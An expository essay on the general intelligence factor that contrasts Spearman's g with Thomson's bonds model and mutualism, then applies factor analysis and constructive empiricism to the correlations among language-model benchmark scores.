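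Take four invented tests with loadings of .9 for vocabulary, .8 for patterns, .7 for arithmetic and .6 for digit recall. The theory gives these correlations:

| | Patterns | Arithmetic | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | .72 | .63 | .54 |
| Patterns | | .56 | .48 |
| Arithmetic | | | .42 |

The six correlations come from only four loadings, which constrains their values. If we split the four tests into two pairs and multiply the two correlations, we get the same answer however we pair them: .72 × .42, .63 × .48 and .54 × .56 all equal .3024, because each product contains every loading exactly once. Spearman tested his theory by calculating the differences between such products, which he called tetrads, and checking whether they were close to zero. Six arbitrary correlations would almost never pass this test, so it was informative when real ones came close.

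In real tests *g* typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the differences in scores, according to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*. In the invented example it accounts for 57.5%, the average of the squared loadings. Spearman thought of *g* as a kind of mental energy. Later psychologists proposed mental processing speed, working memory, brain size or the efficiency of nerve cells, but van der Maas and colleagues report that none of these is generally accepted as the single cause. They quote the statistician David Bartholomew, who pointed out that factor analysis (the statistical method Spearman invented for this purpose) shows only that the scores look as we would expect if *g* existed. Some other mechanism might produce the same correlations.

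### Ten thousand bonds

The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed such a mechanism. Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn (2009), in *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence*, date his insight to 1914. He published a first version in 1916, using dice to generate the correlations. Thomson supposed that the mind contains many small components, which he called bonds, and that each test draws on a sample of them. He never specified exactly what the bonds were, but they might include inherited genes, pieces of information, practised skills and small habits of thought.

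Suppose there are 10,000 bonds, that each person has each bond with a probability of one half, independently of the others, and that a person's score on a test is the number of the test's bonds they have. The vocabulary test uses a random 81% of the bonds, the pattern test a random 64%, arithmetic 49% and digit recall 36%. Vocabulary then uses 8,100 bonds and patterns 6,400, and by chance they share about 81% of the 6,400, or 5,184. The correlation between two such scores is the number of shared bonds divided by the square root of the product of the two tests' totals. The square root of 8,100 × 6,400 is 7,200, so the correlation is about 5,184/7,200, or .72.

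In general, if two tests sample proportions *p*₁ and *p*₂ of *N* bonds, their correlation is

*p*₁*p*₂*N* / √(*p*₁*N* × *p*₂*N*) = √(*p*₁*p*₂).

For the other five pairs this gives .63, .54, .56, .48 and .42, the same table as before, so the tetrads are zero here too. Yet nobody in this model has a general ability that enters into every test. Each person has some bonds and lacks others, and the tests correlate because they draw on some of the same bonds. The table of correlations alone therefore gives a likelihood ratio of 1 between Spearman's model and Thomson's, however many people took the tests.

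Thomson concluded that chance alone explains the pattern. Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, replies that chance is not enough, because the four proportions are fixed features of the tests. Thomson himself compared them to loadings on *g*. The model also assumes that any bond could help with any test. Tredoux thinks this makes every bond a small piece of general ability, and that Thomson therefore assumed the general factor he claimed to do without.

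Tredoux is right that Thomson's result depends heavily on the random overlap. Suppose that arithmetic and digit recall shared 2,500 bonds, because both involve numbers, instead of the 1,764 expected by chance. Their correlation would be 2,500/4,200, or about .60, where Spearman's theory requires .42, and the tetrads would no longer be zero. Thomson's model mimics a single factor only when the tests sample bonds without regard to any structure the bonds have. But "any bond may be useful anywhere" still differs from "one thing is useful everywhere", since 64% of the bonds in the invented example have nothing to do with digit recall.

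Spearman and Thomson argued for decades without settling whether the general factor has one cause or many. Thomson calculated 1,078,110 correlations by hand to show how a model with only twelve bonds would behave. In 1927 Spearman answered "yet another paper" by asking Thomson to pause and consider whether he had understood his opponents. Raymond Cattell, a former pupil of Spearman, later remembered "something near panic" on learning that random components could account for Spearman's results.

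Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck, two psychologists who defended *g*, raised three objections to Thomson, which van der Maas and colleagues (2006) repeat. First, if a high loading means that a test draws on many bonds, complex tests should have the highest loadings, but some narrow tests have high loadings. Second, some seemingly unrelated tests, such as scanning a picture and scanning one's memory, correlate highly, whereas repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards correlate only modestly. Third, brain damage sometimes destroys one skill and spares the rest, whereas losing bonds should weaken every skill somewhat.

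These objections carried a lot of weight, and few researchers took up Thomson's model. But the objections depend on the auxiliary assumption that we can tell by looking at two tasks whether they share many components. Nobody has a list of the bonds, so a defender of the model can always say that picture scanning and memory scanning have more in common than they seem to. This reply is legitimate, but a model that can fit any pattern of overlap gains little support from the pattern that turns up. Jensen himself considered the model too vague to refute directly. By 2017 van der Maas had also become unsure whether the facts behind the three objections are robust, as *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) explains.

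### Abilities that help each other grow

The 2006 paper by van der Maas and colleagues added a third account, taken from ecology. If researchers measured many small lakes for water quality, plant life and the number and variety of fish, and lakes that did better on one measure tended to do better on the others, a factor analysis would produce a general factor of lakes. The plants, fish and water affect each other, and that could be enough to make the measures correlate without a single underlying cause.

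Abilities may affect each other in the same way while a child grows up. A better short-term memory makes it easier to develop good strategies, and good strategies make memory more efficient. Language helps thought and thought helps language. The authors call this mutualism, the biologists' word for species that benefit one another, and they write it as an equation for the growth of each ability:

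d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *a*ᵢ*x*ᵢ(1 − *x*ᵢ/*K*ᵢ) + *a*ᵢ Σⱼ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ*x*ᵢ/*K*ᵢ, summing over all the other abilities *j*.

Here *x*ᵢ is the level of ability *i*, *a*ᵢ is how fast it grows, and *K*ᵢ is the limit that it would reach on its own, given the person's biology. *M*ᵢⱼ is how much ability *j* helps ability *i*. The first term describes growth that starts slowly, speeds up and levels off. The second adds the help from the other abilities. Growth stops when the right-hand side is zero, which happens when

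*x*ᵢ = *K*ᵢ + Σⱼ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ.

So every ability ends up at its own limit plus a contribution from each of the others.

Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with sixteen abilities each. They drew every person's sixteen limits independently, with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and set every *M* to .05. With these values the sixteen equations have a simple solution:

*x*ᵢ = (*K*ᵢ + 0.2 × the sum of all sixteen limits) / 1.05.

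An average ability therefore reaches 12, four times what it would reach alone. The first part of the formula differs between abilities, but the second part is the same for all sixteen abilities of one person. The variances give a correlation of 1.04/2.04, or .51, between any two abilities. The simulated correlations were close to .5, and a single-factor model fitted the data well.

For comparison, the authors also simulated people whose abilities did not help each other but whose limits correlated at .5, as we would expect if the limits had a single underlying cause. The results looked almost the same. Without either the help or the correlated limits, the correlations between abilities fell to about zero.

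No single quantity causes the correlations in the mutualism simulation. One person may do well on everything because their limits for memory are unusually high, another because their limits for language are high, and a third because none of their limits is particularly low. In Spearman's theory, by contrast, people do equally well overall because they have about the same amount of the general factor.

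The result holds even when abilities don't all help each other by the same amount. Varying the strengths at random, so that about 5% of the effects were harmful, still gave positive correlations throughout. Dividing the sixteen abilities into four groups, with strong help inside each group (.08) and weak help between groups (.02), gave four group factors that correlated with each other. This is closer to what real intelligence tests produce than a single factor.

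### How much *g* does each person have?

Even if Spearman was right and one factor does produce the scores on our four tests, we couldn't calculate exactly how much *g* each person has from those scores, even if the tests had no measurement error. The theory posits five hidden quantities for each person, *g* and the four specific parts, but we have only four scores.

The best estimate of *g* is a weighted average of the four scores. The share of the variation in *g* that this estimate captures is

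ρ² = *S*/(1 + *S*), where *S* is the sum of λ²/(1 − λ²) over the tests.

For loadings of .9, .8, .7 and .6, *S* is 4.26 + 1.78 + 0.96 + 0.56, or 7.56, and ρ² is .883. The other 11.7% of the variation in *g* is unrelated to the four scores. Countless sets of numbers could serve as this remainder, because the theory requires only that it have the right variance and not correlate with any of the tests.

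Any set of *g* scores that satisfies the theory consists of a part estimated from the tests and a remainder. Reversing the sign of the remainder for everybody produces a second set that has the same loadings on all four tests and satisfies the theory just as well. The correlation between the two sets is .883 − .117, or about .77. Louis Guttman showed in 1955 that the lowest possible correlation between two admissible sets of factor scores is 2ρ² − 1, where ρ² is the share of the factor's variance that the tests predict (.883 here). Statisticians call this lack of a unique set of scores factor indeterminacy.

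The difference can be large for an individual. Someone whose estimate is half a standard deviation above average might have a *g* of .84 in one set and .16 in the other, and the test results would not favour either figure. Testing more people doesn't help, because the gap is the same in a population of any size, but adding tests does. Four more tests with the same loadings would raise the lowest correlation from .77 to about .88, provided that they measure the same *g* as the first four. If the tests were so weak that ρ² was only .5, two admissible sets of scores could be uncorrelated.

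This underdetermination arises within a single theory, so it would remain even if everyone accepted Spearman's account. It is also compatible with Thomson's bonds, because a variable that Thomson could define is one of the admissible versions of *g*.

### Can *g* be a count of bonds?

Suppose we count how many of the 10,000 bonds each person has. By the same formula as before, this total correlates with the vocabulary score at 8,100/√(8,100 × 10,000), which is .9. Its correlations with patterns, arithmetic and digit recall are .8, .7 and .6. These four correlations equal the tests' loadings on *g*. Among people with the same total, the four tests no longer correlate with each other, so the total has the properties that Spearman's theory gives *g*. His equations stay true if we replace *g* with the number of bonds, suitably scaled.

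Does this mean that Spearman and Thomson had the same theory? *Evolution of Quine's Thinking on the Thesis of Underdetermination* (Adeel, 2015) quotes and explains a criterion that Quine proposed in 1975 for deciding such questions. If we swap the words "electron" and "molecule" throughout a physics textbook, the new book contradicts the old one, since it attributes to molecules what the old one attributes to electrons. But both lead us to expect the same observations, because no observation report contains either word. Most people would say that the two books express one theory in different terms, and Quine agreed.

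So two formulations can contradict each other and still express the same theory. On Quine's account, they do if they have the same observable consequences and we can redefine the terms of one to make it logically equivalent to the other. Underdetermination requires two systems that agree on all observations but contradict each other, and that no such redefinition can make equivalent. Quine applied this criterion to whole systems of the world, not to single hypotheses about test scores, but it is useful on a smaller scale too. He also doubted that we could ever be sure of having found a genuine case, since there might be a redefinition that was "subtle and complex and forever undiscovered".

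We can define Spearman's *g* as a count of Thomson's bonds, but we can't define the bonds in terms of *g* and the specific factors, because Spearman's theory contains five numbers per person and Thomson's contains 10,000 separate facts. Two people may have the same five numbers but quite different bonds. By Quine's criterion the theories are therefore different, at least if Thomson meant the bonds seriously. In 1950 he suggested that the dispute would disappear if his opponents treated factors as statistical coefficients, with perhaps no more reality than an index of the cost of living. Tredoux notes that Thomson dropped the suggestion from the next edition of his book, a year later.

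Mutualism is harder to translate. The natural candidate for *g* is the sum of a person's sixteen limits, which all their abilities share. This sum correlates at .97 with any admissible *g*, but it is not itself admissible, because the abilities still have a slight negative correlation of about −.07 among people with the same sum. For these people, a higher limit for one ability leaves less for the others. To get an exact *g*, we would have to add to the sum a quantity that corresponds to nothing in the mutualism model.

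### One model with three stories

In some cases a complete translation does exist. Kruis and Maris (2016), in *Three representations of the Ising model*, proved this for tests whose items are simply right or wrong. They began with three models that explain the correlations between items in different ways:

- In the Rasch model, a standard model of test results, a hidden ability makes every right answer more likely. People with the same ability get different items right independently of each other.
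- In the Curie–Weiss model, which physicists use for magnets, nothing is hidden. The items influence each other directly, as neighbouring atoms in a magnet tend to line up.
- In the common-effect model, the items are independent of each other, but they jointly influence some outcome, and the researcher has looked only at cases in which that outcome occurred.

The third mechanism is selective sampling. Even if vocabulary and arithmetic were unrelated in the general population, they would correlate in a sample of children recruited mainly from classes for the gifted and classes for struggling pupils, because children who are good at both or bad at both would be more common in that sample.

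The proof that the first two models agree depends on a formula that the mathematician Mark Kac used in the 1960s:

e^(*a*²) = (1/√π) ∫ e^(2*a*θ − θ²) dθ.

In the magnet model, the probability of a pattern of right and wrong answers depends on the square of their sum, and this square connects the items to each other. Kac's formula replaces the square with an average over a new variable, θ. For any fixed value of θ the items are independent, just as they are for any fixed ability in the Rasch model. θ therefore plays the role of a hidden ability, although the magnet model was defined without one. Kruis and Maris show that the equivalence also holds for more realistic versions, in which pairs of items influence each other by different amounts and there are several hidden abilities. They conclude that the three models are one model with three interpretations.

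In the simplest case, where all the abilities help each other equally, the mutualism model also implies the same correlations as a one-factor model with equal loadings, and it has the same number of adjustable quantities. Van der Maas and colleagues state this in a footnote and add that other versions of mutualism, such as one in which the helping relations form a circle, do not match any factor model.

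Norton (2003), in *Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory?*, gives a general reason to expect such results. To prove that two theories agree about everything observable, we have to describe everything observable that each theory implies, and usually the only manageable way to do this is through the theory's own hidden quantities. A proof short enough for a journal article therefore has to match up the hidden parts of the two theories. Sometimes all the parts match, as with matrix mechanics and wave mechanics, which began in the 1920s as separate quantum theories but can be converted into each other. In other cases one theory has a part left over. Hendrik Lorentz believed in an ether with a state of absolute rest, and Einstein's special relativity implies the same measurements without it. Norton argues that a part that makes no difference to any observation is probably superfluous, in which case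 the two theories are one theory in different words. He therefore thinks known examples of equivalent theories are poor evidence that theories in general have real rivals. He grants that nothing forces us to see them this way, and Lorentz went on believing in the ether long after 1905.

Norton's argument fits the bonds rather well. Only a few lines of arithmetic were needed to show that Spearman's and Thomson's models give the same correlations, and the two matched through the total number of bonds. That leaves only the question of which particular bonds a person has. If this made no difference to anything we could observe, as with the ether's state of rest, Norton would have good reason to call it superfluous. But the proof covers only the correlations between scores, and which bonds a person has might well affect what they learn from a lesson or lose after a stroke.

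The same limit applies to Kruis and Maris's models, which predict the same frequency for each pattern of answers when we leave people alone. The models predict different results if we teach somebody one of the items, because only in the magnet model does a change in one item directly change the others. The third model also fits poorly with the evidence from intelligence tests, since the positive correlations appear in many populations and not just in oddly selected samples. In their review of network theories, *Evolving networks of human intelligence*, Savi, Marsman and van der Maas (2021) make the general point that mathematically equivalent models need not describe equally plausible mechanisms. Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary (2013), in *Measuring mental capacity*, likewise call the bonds model and the *g* model statistically indistinguishable but say that they give radically different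 accounts of how the brain works.

### Disagreeing and failing to understand

Quine's criterion applies only if we understand both theories well enough to compare them, and the historian Thomas Kuhn doubted that we always can. He argued that scientific terms get their meaning from the whole theory in which they occur, so scientists working in very different frameworks may use the same word for different things and misunderstand each other. His best-known example is "mass", which he argued means different things in Newton's physics and Einstein's. He called such theories incommensurable, meaning they lack a common measure. This problem differs from underdetermination because it is unclear whether incommensurable theories make competing claims at all.

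The philosopher Donald Davidson objected that the idea of incommensurability undermines itself. He took it to mean that we cannot translate one theory's language into the other's. But if we could translate nothing somebody said, we would have no reason to think they were stating a theory, let alone a rival one. If we can translate most of it, we already share a great deal with them, and what remains looks like ordinary disagreement or an unfamiliar word that somebody can explain. Kuhn himself used modern English to describe how scientists thought before a revolution. Davidson's argument is strong against a complete failure of translation, but less damaging to the modest claim that a few central terms have no exact equivalent and that this causes confusion.

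As Adeel points out, Quine held that several conflicting translations may fit the evidence equally well, not that translation fails. Spearman and Thomson both understood the question they disagreed about, which was whether *g* is a single thing that causes scores or a summary of many things that do. Spearman complained that Thomson misrepresented him "time after time", but this was not the kind of misunderstanding Kuhn described. Thomson had explained how the proportion of bonds in a test corresponds to its loading on *g*, and a reader can check that translation by hand.

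### Evidence beyond the correlations

The scores themselves may provide further evidence to separate the three accounts. In *Latent Variable Models and Networks*, van Bork, Rhemtulla and colleagues (2019) look at partial correlations, which measure how strongly two tests correlate among people with the same scores on all the other tests. In our example, the one-factor theory implies that the correlation between arithmetic and digit recall falls from .42 to .09 once we hold vocabulary and patterns constant. The correlation stays above zero because the other two tests measure *g* imperfectly. In a sparse network, where many abilities have no direct link, some partial correlations should be exactly zero. Van Bork and colleagues propose a statistical test based on such differences. Distinguishing .09 from zero reliably takes almost 900 people, and the test cannot help with networks in which every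 ability is directly linked to every other.

*The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model*, a page from the statistician Cosma Shalizi's online notebooks, suggests another possible way to distinguish one cause from many. In a one-factor model, people's expected scores on four tests all lie along a single line because they depend only on *g*, whereas with many bonds they can lie anywhere. Testing the same people often enough to average out the noise might show which is the case. But if Spearman's specific factors are lasting abilities, they would also move people off the line, so this method would not distinguish the models.

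A more direct approach is to teach people something. Suppose a course raises vocabulary scores. On Spearman's theory, if the course raised *g*, scores on all the other tests should rise in proportion to their loadings, and if it raised only the factor specific to vocabulary, none of them should. On Thomson's theory, only the tests that use the bonds the course supplied should improve. In our example, about 1,700 of the 10,000 bonds serve vocabulary and patterns but neither arithmetic nor digit recall. Teaching those bonds would raise the vocabulary and patterns scores and leave the other two unchanged, which Spearman could explain only by supposing that two unrelated specific factors had improved together.

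Mutualism implies that a lasting gain in one ability spreads to all the abilities it helps, but the effect may be small. In the simulation with sixteen abilities, permanently raising one of them by a standard deviation raises each of the others by a sixth of a standard deviation. By the usual standards, an experiment would need more than 500 children in each group to detect a difference of this size on any one test. The gain also has to last, because in this model the final levels depend on the limits and on how much the abilities help each other, not on where a child started. If a course pushes an ability above its natural level and then ends, the gain fades, and so do the benefits to the other abilities.

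Van der Maas and colleagues (2017) write that transfer from one ability to another is often weak and limited to related abilities. All three accounts are compatible with this. Spearman can say that training improves mostly specific factors, Thomson that it supplies bonds that only a few tests use, and van der Maas that his model needs only weak links between abilities. A large gain on distant tests after training on one narrow task would have been more informative, although defenders of *g* could still have said that the training had raised *g*.

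Studies of children's development offer a better chance of telling the accounts apart, because the accounts differ about the order of events. If mutualism is right, a child with a larger vocabulary today should make more progress in reasoning over the next few years than a child with the same reasoning score and a smaller vocabulary. On the simplest version of the *g* theory, vocabulary and reasoning grow together because *g* grows, and neither helps the other. Savi and colleagues, who advocate mutualism, cite six studies from 2017 to 2020 as growing evidence for it over *g*, and van der Maas co-authored some of those studies. Even where a study finds the predicted pattern, the cause might be good schooling or a supportive home that raises vocabulary first and reasoning later, without either ability helping the other.

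In 1949 Nancy Bayley reported that test results from the first three years of life had almost no correlation with results at eighteen, whereas results from age eleven onwards predicted them well. Mutualism explains this easily, since on that theory abilities start out unconnected and their starting levels don't affect their final levels. But a defender of *g* can reply that tests for babies measure something else because they can't use language.

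The psychologist Gilles Gignac has also used evidence from child development to argue against mutualism. He finds that *g* is stable from about age three, but if abilities come to support each other only gradually, the correlations should still be growing at that age. He thinks a web of mutual influences is very unlikely to produce a pattern that one factor can summarise. Such a web should produce leftover correlations, and he looked for them in several datasets and found none. Van der Maas and Kees-Jan Kan replied that his main premise is wrong. The equal-help simulation shows that a web of influences can produce a single factor, but not how often a realistic web would do so.

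Savi and colleagues admit that existing network theories describe abilities only once they have stopped growing, and that researchers have not yet established whether the correlations between tests strengthen or weaken with age. The developmental evidence therefore favours mutualism slightly at most. More than one account may also be true. In 2017 van der Maas and colleagues proposed a model that contains all three mechanisms: abilities that help each other, tests that draw on several abilities at once, and a few central processes, such as working memory, that affect nearly everything. If something like this is right, a correlation of .72 between two tests has several sources, and researchers would need experiments and long-term studies to find out how much each contributes.

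## The general factor in language-model scores and what constructive empiricism says of it

Language models that do well on one benchmark, a standard set of test questions, tend to do well on others. Spearman and Thomson argued about the same pattern in people. Researchers have now fitted factor models to language models' scores, and they disagree about whether the factor they find is a general ability or a by-product of something else, such as model size. A constructive empiricist can use the factor without taking a side.

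### One factor in twelve tests

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, started with 3,862 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, where the company Hugging Face published scores for openly available models. Many entries were near-copies of others, which would inflate the correlations, so they removed near-duplicates, leaving 591 models. They then assembled twelve tests of everyday reasoning, mathematics, history, law, medicine and general knowledge.

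All 66 correlations between the twelve tests were positive. They averaged .73, compared with about .45 to .50 for people. Part of the gap probably comes from the tests. A model doesn't get tired and can answer thousands of questions, so chance affects its scores less than a person's. The six shortest tests correlated at .63 on average. The tests also cover a narrower range than a full human intelligence test, which would include spatial puzzles.

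Ilić and Gignac had expected four abilities beneath a general one, following a leading theory of human abilities: reasoning, mathematical knowledge, reading, and specialised knowledge. That model failed, because for two of the abilities it estimated a negative amount of leftover variation, which is impossible. A single factor on its own also fitted poorly. The model they settled on was

score on test *i* = λᵢ × *g* + μᵢ × *k* + specific part of test *i*,

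where *g* enters every test and *k* enters only the six tests of reading and specialised knowledge.

Researchers judge such a model by comparing the correlations it implies with the ones they observed. The comparative fit index, or CFI, is 0 if the model does no better than assuming that no tests correlate, and 1 if it fits perfectly. By convention, a CFI of at least .95 indicates a good fit. This model reached .984, and *g* accounted for 65.6% of the variation in the scores. But Ilić and Gignac revised the model on the same data, and they let three pairs of similar tests correlate for reasons other than *g*. The .984 therefore shows that the model describes these scores well, which is less impressive than predicting them.

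Ilić and Gignac also found a correlation of .54 between *g* and a model's number of parameters, the adjustable numbers it learns in training and a common measure of its size. *g* rose steeply up to about ten billion parameters and more slowly after that. They leave open whether *g* is a kind of intelligence or only achievement, meaning how much a model has picked up in training.

### Is it just the size of the model?

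In an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) argues that the factor is mostly a stand-in for model size. Kearns analysed the scores of 4,395 models from a later version of the same leaderboard on 19 kinds of puzzle, such as spotting sarcasm or keeping track of shuffled objects. An ordinary factor model with five factors again produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation that the five explained together. A curve based on the number of parameters predicted 47.4% of the variation in this dominant factor. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor is an illusion and that Ilić and Gignac's general ability is best explained in the same way.

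The thesis's own figures suggest something in between. Scores on different puzzles correlated at .64 on average. When Kearns subtracted from each score what size alone would predict, the average fell to .48. If the factor were nothing but size, it should have fallen to about zero. Suppose instead that one factor produces the whole correlation of .64 and that size accounts for 47.4% of that factor. Removing the effect of size then takes .64 × .474, or .303, out of both the shared variation and the total, which leaves a correlation of

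(.64 − .303) / (1 − .303) = .48.

This matches Kearns's observation that only about half of the general factor seems to vary with the number of parameters.

The other half could still reflect another kind of scale, since two models with seven billion parameters each may have learned from very different amounts of text. But parameter count alone predicts performance poorly. In a second experiment, Kearns left out one kind of puzzle at a time, estimated each model's capabilities from the rest, and used them to predict the missing scores. Predictions for the strongest fifth of the models had an average squared error of 1.16, compared with 3.56 for predictions from size alone.

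Kearns's main evidence is a model in which size influences the factors and scores follow an S-shaped curve that levels off near the top and near the guessing rate. Three factors replaced the dominant one in this model, with 41%, 36% and 14% of the explained variation. Kearns also fitted the S-shaped curve without size, and the split was almost the same (41%, 37% and 14%). So the change of curve broke up the dominant factor, and including size had little effect on the split. Including size improved two measures that weigh fit against complexity, but slightly worsened the measures of fit alone (the CFI fell from .984 to .978).

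One dominant factor can also become two without any change in the data or the fit. If a model has several factors, we can rotate them, much as we can redraw the grid on a map without moving the towns. Suppose test A has loadings of .7 on a general factor and .4 on another factor, and test B has loadings of .7 and −.4. Their correlation is .7 × .7 − .4 × .4, or .33. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the loadings become .78 and .21 for A and .21 and .78 for B, and the correlation is still .33. Each test now depends mainly on a different ability instead of a shared general one, and the scores give us no reason to prefer either description.

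Even if the general factor matched model size very closely, it could still be an ability. If we tested children aged four to fourteen, nearly all their scores would rise together and the general factor would mostly track age, but the older children would still be better readers. Age helps to explain why their abilities differ, and size may do the same for language models. Ilić and Gignac cite an experiment in which Google trained its PaLM 2 model in four sizes and found that the larger versions did better across 27 benchmarks, so size does seem to cause some of the improvement. Larger size could improve scores by raising one general ability, as Spearman's theory suggests, or by supplying more of Thomson's small components.

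### Six structures for one leaderboard

*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six possible ways of organising the abilities of language models. It used 4,287 models' answers to individual questions from six benchmarks, which test instruction following, difficult puzzles, mathematics, graduate-level science, informal reasoning and general knowledge. The benchmarks contain too many questions to analyse together, so the researchers drew a small random sample from each, fitted all six structures, and repeated this 400 times.

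They judged each structure by how well it reproduced the correlations (the CFI) and how well it predicted answers they had held back. A prediction score of 1 is perfect, and .5 is no better than chance. The table gives the median results.

| Structure | CFI | Prediction of held-back answers |
|---|---|---|
| Six unrelated abilities, one per benchmark | .31 | .90 |
| One general factor | .70 | .87 |
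| A general factor that acts through six benchmark abilities | .76 | .89 |
| Six correlated abilities | .76 | .55 |
| A general factor plus six unrelated benchmark factors | .80 | .91 |
| A general factor plus six correlated benchmark factors | .86 | .58 |

None of the six structures reaches a CFI of .95, so all of them leave some of the correlations unexplained. The two measures also rank the structures differently. The structure with the highest CFI predicted held-back answers little better than a coin toss, probably because it is flexible enough to fit accidents in the sample. The structure with six unrelated abilities had by far the lowest CFI but predicted almost as well as any other. This makes sense because, for example, a model's results on other mathematics questions are the best guide to whether it will get a new one right, and one can ignore the other benchmarks.

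Hardy and colleagues prefer a model with a general factor plus unrelated benchmark factors, which did well on both measures. They warn that this type of model tends to exaggerate the general factor in human data, and that nobody has studied whether it does so for language models. Flexible structures also still fit well after the researchers randomly shuffled which questions belonged to which benchmark. They write that choosing the best statistical model "is not ontology", meaning that it does not settle what exists.

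The choice still affects how models rank. When the researchers ranked the models by the general factor, adjusted for who had submitted them and how they had been tuned, only one model from the top 1% of the original leaderboard stayed in the top 1%. The two rankings were more alike lower down, and overall they correlated at .86.

### Accepting a theory without believing it

Bas van Fraassen proposed constructive empiricism in *The Scientific Image* (1980). Scientific realists hold that science aims at literally true theories and that accepting a theory means believing it. Van Fraassen holds that science aims only at empirically adequate theories, meaning theories whose claims about observable things are true, and that accepting a theory requires believing only that it is empirically adequate.

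Van Fraassen reads theories literally. He takes their claims to be true or false, including any claims they imply about what exists. Some earlier philosophers tried to reinterpret theories, for example by treating talk of electrons as shorthand for talk of instrument readings. Thomson's comparison of factors to a cost-of-living index was a similar reinterpretation. Read literally, a factor model implies that there is a quantity that differs between language models and affects all their scores. A constructive empiricist understands this claim exactly as a realist does but doesn't have to believe it.

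A theory is empirically adequate if the observable facts fit into the larger structure it describes. Test scores can be laid out in a spreadsheet with a row for each language model and a column for each test. A factor model adds hidden columns for *g*, *k* and the specific parts, with rules for how these relate to each other and to the scores. The model is empirically adequate if the visible columns fit into some completed spreadsheet that obeys the rules. Someone can believe this without believing that the hidden columns record something real. Factor indeterminacy is also less troubling on this view, because an empiricist doesn't have to decide which of the many admissible sets of *g* scores is the true one.

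For van Fraassen, observation means perception with the unaided senses. Someone looking through a microscope sees an image, and whether the image shows a cell is a further question. What we can observe depends on our human capacities, so we need science to find the limits. With language models, we can observe the text on the screen and the printed table of scores, but not a general ability. We can't observe the currents in the chips that produce the text either, so the empiricist's caution also applies outside psychology.

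Accepting a theory also involves a commitment to work with it. People who accept a theory describe new results in its terms, use it to explain things, and bet that it will account for future results, so they can talk exactly as believers do. A 2020 survey by James Beebe and Finnur Dellsén suggests that working scientists' attitudes largely fit this account.

Van Fraassen claims that science does not require belief in electrons or in a general factor. He does not rest this view on the underdetermination argument, which says that empirically equivalent rivals make it irrational to believe any theory. He holds that people are rational as long as their beliefs are consistent and coherent, so someone who believes in electrons or a general factor need not be making a mistake. Believing that a theory is empirically adequate already goes beyond the evidence, but believing that it is true is riskier,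 and he denies that taking the smaller risk justifies taking the larger one.

### Using the factor as an agnostic

Someone who is agnostic about whether *g* is real can use a factor model for almost everything a believer can. Because Ilić and Gignac's tests correlate at .73 on average, a language model that scores one standard deviation above the mean on one test should score roughly .73 of a standard deviation above it on another. An engineer can use this to skip an expensive test, or to notice that a model did suspiciously well on one benchmark, whose questions may have been in its training data. These uses work equally well whether *g* is one ability, thousands of small ones or partly a by-product of model size.

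Other uses depend on what explains the scores. If a developer trains a model on mathematics, it matters whether the training will improve the model at everything or only at mathematics. The results of such training are observable, and an empirically adequate theory has to get them right, so an empiricist has as much reason as a realist to run the experiment. An empiricist can leave open any difference between two theories that would remain after every such experiment.

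Strictly speaking, the factor models of the leaderboard aren't empirically adequate, because the correlations they imply differ from the observed ones. The philosopher Richard Healey objects to van Fraassen that scientists often accept theories they know cannot account for all the phenomena, and the leaderboard is a good example. One could say that researchers accept a factor model for some purposes and within some margin of error. This seems sensible, but it is a weaker attitude than the one van Fraassen described, and someone has to decide how large the margin may be.

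### Does a factor model make sense only to realists?

The psychologists Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden argued in 2003 that models with latent variables make sense only if the variables exist. They considered two ways to avoid this conclusion. An operationalist identifies a variable with the procedure for measuring it, so general ability is whatever these twelve tests measure. But then a thirteenth test would measure something else by definition, whereas latent variable models are meant to let different tests measure the same thing. A constructivist regards the variable as something researchers have made up. But researchers who estimate a variable allow that their estimate may be wrong, and it is hard to see how it could be wrong if there is no true value.

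Borsboom and his colleagues also point to the direction of dependence in the models. Socio-economic status is a summary of income, education and occupation, so a pay rise raises a person's status. In a factor model, the dependence runs the other way, from *g* to the scores. Someone who thinks *g* is only a summary would therefore do better to average the scores.

Much of this argument does not affect constructive empiricism. The objections to operationalism and constructivism concern what a factor model means, and van Fraassen, who reads theories literally, already agrees with the realists about that. A constructive empiricist agrees that the model posits a real quantity with a true value, but suspends judgement about whether the model is true.

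The argument about direction is harder to answer, because an agnostic needs some reason to prefer a factor model to a plain average. The reason can be practical, since a factor model gives less weight to noisy tests, keeps knowledge apart from the general factor, and may predict new scores better. Realists will ask why it should predict well if nothing corresponds to *g*. Van Fraassen's general answer is that scientists keep the theories that succeed and drop the rest, so it is no surprise that the surviving ones work. A more specific answer for benchmarks is that many small components or a common dependence on training data could produce the same regularities without a single general ability.

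Borsboom and his colleagues themselves limit what a realist can claim. A factor model describes differences between people, and one variable may account for those differences even if no such quantity is at work inside each person. The same applies to language models. If every model on the leaderboard had the same general ability, the scores would show no general factor, however able the models were. Kearns's subtraction of size suggests that the factor would also be weaker among models of equal size. The 65.6% that Ilić and Gignac report therefore describes a particular collection of models and does not show how any one of them works.

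### What makes a benchmark a test of reasoning?

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the attribute it is said to measure. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares psychologists' three main accounts of it as they apply to language models.

- On Borsboom's causal account, a test measures an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A thermometer measures temperature because temperature exists and moves the mercury.
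- Samuel Messick, and later Michael Kane, asked whether the evidence justifies the conclusions that people draw from a score and the uses they make of it. A high reasoning score might justify using a model to sort legal documents but not to give legal advice.
- Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955 that an attribute gets its meaning from its place in a network of laws and correlations, which they called a nomological network. Reasoning is whatever shows itself in syllogisms and number series, goes together with a good memory to a certain degree, and so on. A test of reasoning is valid if its scores behave as the network predicts.

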